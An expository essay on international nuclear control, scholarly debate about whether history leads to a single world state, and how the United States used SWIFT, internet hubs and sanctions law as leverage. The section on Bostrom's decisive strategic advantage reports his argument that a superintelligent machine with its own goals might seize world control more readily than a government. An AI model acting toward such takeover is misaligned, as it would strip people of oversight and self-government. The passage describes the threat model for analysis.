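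International control returned in a weaker form. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Summerscales notes that prospectors had by then found uranium to be much more abundant than people believed in 1946, so a monopoly of the mines was no longer practical. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants and accounts for their material, but governments and companies own the plants.

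The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept such inspection. They promised not to acquire any, while the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept theirs and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors at first looked mainly at material that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until 1991. The agency then obtained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agree to them. If its governing board finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, where the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers are the permanent members and still have the veto.

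The system therefore lacks both the international ownership that Lilienthal's group considered essential and the veto-free punishment that Baruch demanded. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. American and Soviet protection of their allies and the cost of a weapons programme partly explain the difference. Even so, inspection of nationally owned plants has worked better than Lilienthal's group thought possible, without placing any authority above the states.

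## Does history lead to a single world authority? The debate from 1978 to 2014

After the 1946 plan failed, few governments still proposed an authority above the states, but several scholars argued that a world state would emerge without anyone adopting a plan for it. Some projected forward a trend that began before the invention of writing. Others reasoned from the rising cost of war, or from technologies that might let one group outpace everyone else.

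### Fewer and larger states

For most of prehistory, people lived in politically independent bands or villages. *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) dated the first groupings of several villages to about 5000 BC and the first state to about 4000 BC, and argued that villages kept merging faster and faster. In 1978 Carneiro, an American anthropologist, published a count of independent political units. According to *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997), Carneiro's count peaked at 600,000 around 1000 BC, and he projected that it would fall to one by about AD 2300.

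Carneiro also had an explanation for the decline. His 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, compared the Amazon forest, where he had lived in a village of about 145 people, with the coast of Peru. Villages fought in both places. In the forest, a defeated village could move away and clear new land. The Peruvian valleys had desert on either side, so defeated farmers had to stay and submit, and the winners came to rule several villages, then whole valleys.

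Applied to the whole world, the argument implies that larger societies will absorb smaller ones until one remains, because societies fight, none gives up its independence willingly, and losers with nowhere to go must submit. States now claim nearly all habitable land, so losers have no empty land to flee to. Carneiro called the trend irresistible, but by 2005 he was vaguer about the date, telling an interviewer that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

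A simple count of states gives Monaco the same weight as China. The political scientist Rein Taagepera used an "effective number" of states, which gives large ones more weight. To calculate it, he squared each state's share of the world's land, added the squares, and divided one by the total. Two states with half the land each give an effective number of 2. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land give 3. Small states hardly affect the result, which helps when records of them are poor.

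Using areas measured from historical atlases, Taagepera estimated that the effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. He fitted an exponential curve, in which the number falls by the same percentage every year:

N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

Here t is the year AD. The effective number halves about every 365 years on this curve and reaches one around the year 3800. When he used shares of population instead of land, the number fell more slowly, reaching one around 4300.

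The date at which Carneiro's figures reach a single independent unit depends heavily on the curve fitted to them. His 1978 peak was 600,000 units in 1000 BC, and he put the number at 193 in 2005. If the decline was exponential, the number halved about every 260 years and would reach one around AD 3970. In the 2005 lecture he gave a different peak, half a million in 1500 BC, which moves the date to about 4350. A straight line from the 1978 peak falls by 200 units a year and would have reached one in 2006. To reach one by 2300, the number would have to halve every 39 years from 2005, more than six times as fast as its average over the previous three thousand years.

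Other researchers obtained different dates. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) scored the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions over 12,000 years and fitted a quadratic curve. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updated the earlier work on effective numbers. Taagepera's 1997 article also reports two older forecasts, by Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano.

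| Forecast | What it extends | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Growth of the largest empires | 50 per cent chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by land | About 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Score for political integration | By 5000 |
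| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by land | About 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Several measures combined | By 4600 |

Taagepera was sceptical of these projections, including the one from his own equation. Past values of the effective number by land area lay up to ten times above or below his curve. The lower edge of that band reaches one around 2600 and the upper edge about 5000. He also found that the effective number by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100 and had never gone lower, and in 1995 it was 15. Many record-breaking empires had grown by claiming deserts, steppe and tundra, and apart from Antarctica no such land is left to claim. Naroll had assumed that the Soviet Union would not shrink, but it broke up 24 years later.

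Using an exponential curve also largely assumes the conclusion, because a number that keeps falling by a fixed percentage must eventually reach one. A curve that levels off at ten or twenty large states would fit the last two centuries at least as well. The long decline is well supported, but its end point and the date when it would be reached are not.

### Why states stop growing

The number of states has risen recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has had 193 since South Sudan joined in 2011. Membership overstates the change because some old countries joined late (Switzerland in 2002), but most of the growth came from the end of the European empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Taagepera's effective number of states by land area also rose, from 9 at the peak of the British empire in 1925 to 24 in 1995.

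The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explained this in *The Size of Nations* (2003). A large country spreads the fixed costs of government, such as an army, courts and embassies, over more taxpayers. But its people are more varied, so more of them live under laws and policies they dislike. A country stops growing when the harm from this disagreement outweighs the saving.

A simplified version of their model, with invented figures, shows the trade-off. Suppose a government costs 100 million pounds a year whatever the size of the country. Suppose also that each extra million inhabitants makes the population more diverse, so policy suits everyone less well, and that this loss is worth 1 pound a head each year. In a country of 10 million, each person pays 10 pounds towards the fixed cost and loses 10 pounds from ill-fitting policy, a total of 20 pounds. The total is 25 pounds with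 either 5 million people (20 plus 5) or 20 million (5 plus 20). If K is the fixed cost and c is the loss to each person from each extra inhabitant, the best size is the square root of K/c, so the fixed cost would have to quadruple for the best size to double.

Free trade and peace both favour small countries. A firm in Denmark can sell to the whole of Europe, so Denmark does not need a large home market. A country that expects no invasion does not need a large army. Alesina and Spolaore therefore expected an open and fairly peaceful world to have many states, as it did after 1945.

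Alesina and Spolaore also considered rulers who maximise their own revenue and need to satisfy only part of the population. Such rulers prefer larger countries than voters would choose, because they can ignore many of the disadvantages of diversity. A federal world government could reduce those disadvantages by leaving most policy to its members. The model is therefore a good explanation of why voters have not merged their countries into one, but a weak reason to think that nobody could conquer them.

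Some scholars regard the recent rise in the number of states as a temporary departure from the long trend. *Global State Formation* argues that decolonisation has partly hidden this trend, which still appears in the growing size of the leading power, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and in the growth of international organisations. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, notes that the average population of nations grew only modestly in the twentieth century despite much war, which fits poorly with Carneiro's theory. One possibility he offers is that political growth took a new form, voluntary federation through the League of Nations and the United Nations. He found a strong statistical link between such federation and population density, but the analysis had only eleven data points, one per decade, and many other things rose along with population in that century.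 UN members have also kept control of their armies, so counting membership as the start of a merger assumes much of what Graber needed to show.

### Wendt's argument from recognition and war

Carneiro expected conquest to unite the world, but the political scientist Alexander Wendt thought it could happen largely by consent. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt adopted Weber's definition of the state and predicted a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

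Wendt's first premise, which comes from the German philosopher Hegel, is that people and groups want others to recognise them as having standing of their own, and will fight when others refuse. His second is that war remains possible without a common power, and that competition among states makes weapons steadily more destructive. Ignoring a group's demands therefore becomes more dangerous. His third is that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable because it leaves somebody's standing unprotected. If all three premises are true, states will keep abandoning one arrangement for another until they form a world state.

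Wendt described five stages. In the first, states accept no limits on war and destroy one another. In the second, they recognise each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars, which become more expensive as weapons improve. In the third, they learn to settle disputes peacefully but have no protection against a government that returns to aggression. In the fourth, they promise to defend any member that is attacked, though each can still withdraw its promise. In the fifth, they can no longer withdraw, because a common authority has the right to command them. Wendt thought this authority would not need a single world army or a uniform culture, as long as it could order a collective response and expect members to obey.

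Critics of world government often say that a political community needs outsiders to define itself against. Wendt replied that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, much as post-war Germany did.

Vaughn Shannon, another political scientist, objected in 2005 that leaders can refuse to take the next step, and that Wendt's earlier work had insisted they were free to decide what a world without government would be like. Wendt had already accepted that leaders could delay the process or reverse it for a time, but he thought the same instabilities would return and push their successors in the same direction. This makes the theory hard to test, because even a century without progress would count only as a delay.

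The third premise is the most doubtful. Nuclear weapons increased the damage war can do more than any earlier invention, and the great powers responded with deterrence and arms control instead of a common government. Deterrence may eventually fail, but Wendt needed to show that it will fail and that the survivors will then unite. The desire for recognition also counts against his argument, because in the twentieth century people in dozens of colonies sought recognition as equals by founding states of their own.

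### Rival coalitions and mutual restraint

The central argument of Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is that other states would ally against any state that tried to unite the world by force. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive and that no higher authority will protect them. A state that grows much stronger than the rest therefore threatens them all, so they have reason to arm or form alliances against it. Coalitions of this kind defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He thought a serious prospect of world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war, since each would want to control the new government or keep its rivals from doing so.

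*Long-Term Trends in World Politics* gives a similar account of the period since the Mongols failed to build a world empire. Several later rulers tried to dominate by conquest, but states that led through navies, bases and alliances outlasted them. On this reading, a state with a great lead usually becomes a hegemon rather than a world ruler.

Most of Waltz's evidence came from modern Europe, and older history supports his theory less. William Wohlforth and eight colleagues, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), examined eight systems of states across more than two thousand years and found no general tendency towards balance. The best-known failure of balancing is the one against the kingdom of Qin. Its six rivals formed alliances, but each wanted the others to do the fighting. Qin bribed their ministers, made separate deals and attacked them one at a time, and by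 221 BC it had conquered them all. Coalitions may also fail to form when the strongest state is far ahead. No alliance formed to match the United States after 1991, though Waltz argued in 2000 that one would come in time.

The Chinese case shows that one state can absorb all its rivals, but only on a regional scale. Qin's armies did not have to cross oceans, and none of its enemies had nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability has changed the problem Waltz described, because a nuclear state can deter a stronger enemy without reliable allies. As long as that capability survives, the failures of ancient coalitions are a poor guide to what a conqueror could achieve against the nuclear powers.

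Daniel Deudney, one of Wohlforth's co-authors, proposed an alternative to both rival states and a world ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that republican thinkers had long feared both anarchy and unlimited government, because people can be killed under either, by each other or by the state. His model was the American union before the Civil War. The states restrained each other by giving a common government limited powers over war and trade, keeping their own militias, and dividing authority so that no office could command everyone.

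Deudney agreed with Wendt that nuclear weapons had made the old system of separate states too dangerous. His remedy was mutual restraints, among them arms control deep enough to stop any government, including his own, from starting a nuclear war quickly. If such restraints can last, ending the danger of war does not require a single global authority. The early American union is only a moderately encouraging example. The founding states shared a language, had similar institutions and had just won a war together, but their union still broke down in 1861 over slavery. The federal government restored it by force and came out of the Civil War much stronger.

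### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader and more cautious prediction than Wendt. His singleton hypothesis, which he thought probably true, is that a singleton will eventually form. Since a singleton need not be a government, evidence against a future world state is only partial evidence against the hypothesis. Bostrom also set no date, so the hypothesis could still be true even if separate states last for many centuries.

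He gave several reasons for it. One was the same long trend towards larger social units, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations. New technologies such as surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI could also make central control easier. A group that gained a decisive lead in AI, or in building machines atom by atom, could use it to stop others from catching up. Finally, people might come to want a singleton because separate states could not solve their common problems, especially after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

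These grounds do not all support the same outcome. A decisive technological lead would probably produce rule by whoever held it, while a shared demand for coordination could produce something closer to Deudney's union. The historical trend has the weaknesses already described. The claim that the technologies would favour a single ruler was largely speculative in 2005, and Bostrom noted that some might do the opposite. Cryptography lets people communicate and trade without a ruler being able to read their messages, and he expected it to matter more as life and business moved online. It would mainly obstruct a singleton that relied on strong central control, rather than one based on a shared moral code, which would depend little on reading messages.

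Bostrom saw four main benefits in a good singleton:

- It could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war.
- It could prevent a race to colonise space that would waste resources everyone might have shared.
- It could distribute the gains from a major breakthrough before one state or small group kept them all. This could happen only if the singleton existed first.
- It could stop evolutionary competition from gradually producing a population whose lives nobody would want.

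The first danger is a bad singleton. A state that adopts a ruinous policy may lose people to emigration, fall behind its rivals or suffer invasion, and its citizens can see better government abroad. A singleton has no neighbours to correct it in these ways, so its mistakes would affect all of civilisation. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this risk by preserving different societies within it. He also mentioned the burden of extra layers of bureaucracy, and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others are strong enough to resist. He added that if people thought these drawbacks outweighed the benefits, their resistance might prevent a singleton from forming.

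### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom developed the point about technological leads in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other means large enough to allow complete world domination. He treated whether the holder would use that advantage to create a singleton as a separate question.

The outcome depended heavily on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the ability of the best systems doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Bostrom thought a very fast transition would probably leave one project ahead, while one that took decades would give rivals time to copy, buy or steal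 what they lacked. He thought either result was possible if the transition took months or a few years.

Bostrom used the American atomic monopoly to consider whether the party in the lead would take control. Human organisations may hold back because they are unsure of success, are unwilling to make the sacrifices required, cannot agree among themselves or do not want unlimited power. He argued that a superintelligent machine might have none of these reasons. A machine with its own goals would then be more likely to take over than a government with the same lead, although a government advised by a superintelligent machine might also feel surer of success. The belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain this kind of advantage is now common enough that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of three main schools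 of thought.

The economist Robin Hanson had doubted that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world in a long 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he repeated his doubts after Bostrom's book appeared. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had both greatly accelerated economic growth, but neither had allowed one small group to outgrow the rest of the world combined, because others copied the new methods or traded with the people who had them. He expected AI to improve through many small advances made in many places, so any single project would depend on tools and ideas from outside. A project that stopped trading with the rest of the economy would have to outperform all of it alone to pull ahead.

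Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions had not improved the minds that produced them, whereas an AI system that could redesign itself might use each improvement to find the next, without waiting for anyone else. He also noted that fairly modest changes separate human brains from those of chimpanzees, yet humans can do enormously more. The two men mainly disagreed about whether intelligence rests on a few powerful insights, which one team might find first, or on a vast number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Neither had direct evidence in 2008, and not much had changed when Bostrom's book came out.

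History partly supports Hanson. Britain led the industrial revolution, and other countries caught up within a century. But at its peak, by Taagepera's figures, the British empire covered about 26 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Britain's early lead in industry helped it hold and extend its rule, though it was not the only cause, since Britain had acquired much of the empire before it industrialised. A technological lead can therefore give a country great power over other people without giving it a decisive strategic advantage.

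### Whether a world dictatorship would last

A singleton might collapse soon after it formed. Taagepera found that the median large state kept more than half its peak territory for only 130 years, and that this had not changed in five thousand years. Of 78 such states that had run their full course, only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. If a world government were equally fragile, a bad one would be disastrous but probably not permanent.

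In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave reasons to think that a totalitarian world government, one that tries to control every part of life, could last longer than earlier totalitarian governments. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed mainly from within, after the leaders who had built their systems died. Later leaders were less committed to those systems and could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign armies to fear, and its officials and subjects would have no freer, richer country to compare it with.

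That would leave the problem of succession, which Caplan thought technology might solve. Medicine that slowed ageing could keep a dictator in office much longer. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify disloyal officials and help a ruler choose successors who shared his beliefs, while better surveillance would expose plots. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. This was his personal judgement, and there is no record of past world governments to check it against.

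Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns gives some support to Caplan's argument about comparison. The shoguns ruled from 1603 and allowed very little foreign contact for more than two centuries. American warships forced the country open in 1853 and 1854, and the regime fell in 1868. But the regime was not totalitarian, and Japan's lords had kept their own armies, which played a large part in overthrowing it. North Korea fits the argument less well, because its ruling family has passed power down through three generations beside a far richer South Korea. Outside examples evidently do not bring down a government that can keep its people from acting on them, so removing those examples may prolong a dictatorship less than Caplan supposed.

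A world ruler would also have to prevent the provinces from breaking away. Carneiro describes the same difficulty in the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia. Its paramount chief found it convenient to leave conquered chiefs in office, and by 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, reduced the risk by replacing conquered chiefs with his brothers and sons. Later empires rotated their governors or set officials to watch one another. If Caplan's loyalty tests worked, they would be a more powerful version of these methods, but a dictator would have to trust the people who ran the tests.

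Caplan thought that people who feared a permanent dictatorship should be wary of even a democratic world government, since it would remove the foreign rivals that had helped to end earlier tyrannies. Bostrom agreed that a singleton might last forever, but thought that separate states might never solve the problems that threaten them all. The choice between their views depends on how likely a worldwide catastrophe is without a common authority and how likely such an authority is to become a dictatorship, and neither of them had more than rough guesses about either probability.

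## How states turned control of payment and data networks into power, 2001 to 2026

Most theories of a world state concerned armies and territory. Since 2001 the United States has also put pressure on other countries through payment and data networks, most of which private firms built to save time and money. The political scientists Farrell and Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state with authority over such a network's central points can turn other countries' dependence on the network into a weapon. Some earlier writers on globalisation had expected power to spread out. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, thought one-sided dependence would shrink as new centres grew and gaps in the network filled in.

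### Why networks grow hubs

A hub is a member of a network that has far more connections than most other members. Hubs appear partly because they reduce the number of connections a network needs. Linking 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while linking each bank to one central exchange would take only 11,000.

Newcomers then make the hub bigger. Suppose nine users are each linked only to the same hub, and a newcomer picks one of the nine links at random and connects to one of its two ends, also at random. The newcomer has one chance in two of joining the hub and one in eighteen of joining any particular user. Real newcomers usually have a stronger reason to choose the hub, because a service is worth more to them when more people already use it. Once nearly everyone has joined, a better rival can succeed only by persuading many users to switch at once.

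Banks came to depend on a single network, SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), which carries payment instructions rather than the money itself. Until the 1970s banks sent these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The bank later known as Citibank developed its own replacement. European banks and Citibank's American competitors did not want to depend on a competitor's system, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels to avoid favouring New York or London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

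Internet traffic became concentrated even though the network's designers wanted it to have no centre, so that messages could be routed around any blockage. According to Farrell and Newman, about 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. They also cite an estimate that 70 per cent of web traffic passes through northern Virginia. The figure comes from a local magazine and is hard to check, but nobody disputes that the area has an exceptional concentration of data centres.

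### Watching traffic and cutting users off

A state that controls a hub can read or copy what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also stop chosen users from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain had both powers before the First World War, when it dominated the world's telegraph cables, shipping insurance and trade finance, and its planners worked out how to use them against an enemy's economy. Germany responded by developing wireless telegraphy.

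A single competitor can remove a network owner's power to isolate users while leaving much of its power to watch them. Suppose nine users can reach each other only through one hub. The hub's owner can read every message and can isolate any user by closing one link. If someone else builds a second hub and connects it to the same nine users, the first owner can no longer isolate anyone on its own, because every pair of users has another route. It can still read whatever passes through its own hub. If users send each message through one of the two hubs at random, the chance that the first hub carries none of ten messages between two people is less than one in a thousand. The two owners could still isolate a user if they agreed to cut that user off.

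Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub on its territory only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub and institutions that can act on that authority. Such institutions include an agency with the power to issue orders and laws that do not forbid those orders. The United States met both conditions in finance, where the Treasury has an office devoted to sanctions. The European Union (EU) had legal authority over SWIFT, but it was slow to decide on sanctions and needed the agreement of every member. On the internet, American agencies could demand data from companies, but Farrell and Newman thought the United States lacked the institutions to make those companies cut off other countries.

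The theory implies that the United States and Europe could use both powers in payments if they agreed, and that the United States could only monitor activity on the internet. This fits the cases in the 2019 article, but the article was written after their outcomes were known and describes them as a plausibility check, so later events are a fairer test.

### Bank records after 2001

Governments noticed the value of SWIFT's records before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access, and SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. After the attacks, the US Treasury issued legally binding orders for the data. SWIFT found these hard to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. The *New York Times* revealed the secret arrangement in 2006.

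In January 2010 SWIFT split its system into separate American and European zones, so the United States lost automatic access to messages stored only in Europe and had to negotiate for them. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement, but in July it accepted a revised one that included safeguards and gave European police the right to request searches.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) shows how much Europe came to rely on the programme. Between December 2018 and November 2021, European governments and Europol, the EU's police agency, asked the Treasury for 508 searches and received 47,845 leads. The Treasury sent another 10,884 leads without a request. Almost half of all the programme's leads went to Europol. The Commission judged the programme a key tool against terrorism, but the evidence is hard for outsiders to assess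 because the Treasury supplied the examples of successful cases, many of them secret, and the number of leads does not measure how many plots the police would otherwise have missed.

European governments had a reason to accept American surveillance of their banks, since they shared in the findings. Through this surveillance, the United States learned of payments between other countries that it could not have discovered by controlling access to its own market.

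### Iran's banks

In 2012 the United States and the EU used SWIFT to cut off Iran's main banks, the first time a country's main banks had been cut off this way. In January an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. A Senate committee then approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, including the central bank, and SWIFT disconnected them. SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

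Iran could still trade through barter, cash, gold and intermediaries, but at a higher cost. Its oil exports fell by about half over the next year or so. An EU oil embargo and American penalties on buyers of Iranian oil took effect in the same months, so the disconnection does not explain the whole fall. But Iranian negotiators made reconnection a priority, and it was part of the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work. This is the best evidence that cutting a country off from a payment network can help change its government's policy.

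The United States left that agreement in 2018 and demanded that SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks again. This time the EU, where SWIFT has its headquarters, objected, but SWIFT gave way to the American threat. Farrell and Newman had thought the United States might struggle to act against united European opposition. It succeeded because SWIFT's member banks also needed dollars, which they obtain through banks in New York. But Iran began enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limit, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Control of payments had helped produce a bargain while the United States offered something in return, but it did not make Iran submit after the United States withdrew the offer.

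### The surveillance disclosed in 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents. They described a programme called PRISM, under which the agency used legal orders to obtain foreigners' emails and other records from American internet companies. Telecommunications companies such as AT&T also helped the agency copy traffic from the internet's main lines. The NSA tapped the links between Google's data centres in different countries without the company's knowledge.

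Other governments spied too, but less of the world's traffic crossed their territory. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, called the American position "a home game for us". European agencies depended on information the Americans chose to share, so their governments protested less forcefully.

The United States did not use its position to cut countries off from the internet. Presidents from Clinton to Obama thought an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies, and they would have found it hard to urge other governments not to control it while doing so themselves. Farrell and Newman also cite American law, which had left online business largely free of government control.

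The disclosures damaged the legal basis for moving data across the Atlantic. The EU's highest court struck down one data transfer agreement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020 because it found that American law did not protect Europeans' data as well as European law did. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) describes the strain on a third agreement, which dates from 2023. This agreement relies on a presidential order to limit American surveillance, and a president can revoke the order without asking Congress. The French politician Philippe Latombe lost a challenge to the agreement in 2025 and appealed to the EU's highest court. Scott did not expect the court to hear arguments before the end of 2026. Meanwhile, Congress has renewed the law that permits the NSA to collect foreigners' data from American companies.

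### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 a US court ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that existing law did not reach data abroad. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Act requires any communications or cloud provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

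Under the CLOUD Act, investigators still need a warrant to read the contents of a message, so the Act reaches particular accounts rather than everyone's traffic. A company can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of certain foreign countries, and governments that sign an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have, can send their own orders directly to American companies. But under the Act, control over data no longer depends on where they are stored. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened.

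### Russia's banks in 2022

Western governments had discussed disconnecting Russia from SWIFT since its seizure of Crimea in 2014. Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, threatened a response "without limits", and the head of the state bank VTB said that disconnection would put the countries involved on the verge of war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, acting with the United States, Britain and Canada, had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, followed in June. The EU left Gazprombank connected because European countries needed it to pay for gas. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which probably mattered more than the disconnections.

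The rouble lost about a third of its value within weeks and recovered by the end of April, helped by strict controls on moving money abroad and by high oil and gas prices. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 per cent in 2022 and grew in each of the next two years. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business, but their cards kept working inside the country because Russia had moved domestic card payments to a national system after 2014.

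The case fits Farrell and Newman's first prediction, since Americans and Europeans agreed and could therefore cut Russian banks off. It also shows how little such a cutoff can achieve against a large, determined state that has had eight years to prepare. Years of threats had not deterred the invasion. The sanctions did not end it, but they made the war more expensive for Russia, especially after December 2023, when the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, although their government opposed the sanctions.

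### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Treasury sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person without permission. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked.

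Microsoft disputed reports that it had cut off the court. The company confirmed the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. It told the *New York Times* that it had consulted the court before acting and had since changed its policies. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft did not suspend their email. The accounts agree that one official lost a service that the court kept. It remains unclear how far the company, the court or fear of the American government determined the outcome.

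Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had largely lost the use of bank cards, even in Europe. The court did not withdraw its warrants in 2025, but it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

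This case goes beyond Farrell and Newman's prediction that the United States could monitor internet users but not cut them off. Sanctions law, which they had discussed mainly in connection with banks, was enough to cut a named person off from an email service. It is unknown whether it would work against an entire country that relies on American cloud companies, but European officials could no longer consider that far-fetched.

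Private companies also influence how this power works. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen argues that the owners of the largest technology companies hold unusually personal power, because billions of people cannot avoid their systems and ordinary regulation hardly constrains them. Some of these owners have withdrawn services from armies, which supports part of her argument. But Cohen also holds that they depend on a strong state for their wealth, and in The Hague an American company changed its service in response to an order from the American government.

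### Encryption and rival payment systems

Encryption spread quickly after 2013. Google encrypted the links between its data centres, and in 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, for about a billion users. Most web traffic is now encrypted, which makes copying it from cables much less useful. But the company that carries a message can often still see who sent it to whom, and courts can still order a company to hand over data it stores in readable form. Encryption also doesn't stop a provider from closing a person's account. Governments have also resisted its spread. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for stored data from new British users after Britain secretly demanded access.

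Attempts to build rival payment systems have had mixed results. In 2018 Heiko Maas, Germany's foreign minister, called for European payment channels that the United States could not control. In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. INSTEX did not remove European companies' fear of losing the American market, which outweighed their desire for Iranian customers.

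Russia's messaging system, which it began building in 2014, works well at home and had several hundred members by 2024, but few of them were large foreign banks. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, which started in 2015, is a more serious competitor. It handled payments worth 175 trillion yuan, about 24 trillion dollars, in 2024, but it settles them in yuan, and many of its users still send their instructions through SWIFT. The yuan made up only about 3 per cent of payments over SWIFT in 2025, while the dollar made up close to half. China has built a second hub in the star network, but most of its users still need the first for most of their business.

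Many cryptocurrency users prefer tokens tied to the dollar, which a company issues and can freeze. In March 2025 the issuer Tether froze more than 25 million dollars' worth held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under American sanctions. Such issuers are hubs of the kind that cryptocurrencies were meant to remove. Farrell and Newman noted Russia's interest in a payment system built on a blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central authority.

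### Keeping data at home

Many governments have passed data-localisation laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015 and blocked the networking site LinkedIn for refusing. In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to keep Indian payment records in India. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes such laws, counted 67 localisation measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021.

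These laws give local police and courts easier access to the data, but they protect it less well from foreign police and courts. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) distinguish localisation from data sovereignty, which also requires control of the equipment and software that store and process the data. US authorities can still use the CLOUD Act to demand records that a hospital keeps in Frankfurt on an American company's servers. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, add that banning foreign providers is expensive, particularly for small countries. Hardly any country could meet their ideal of full control, which extends to chip factories.

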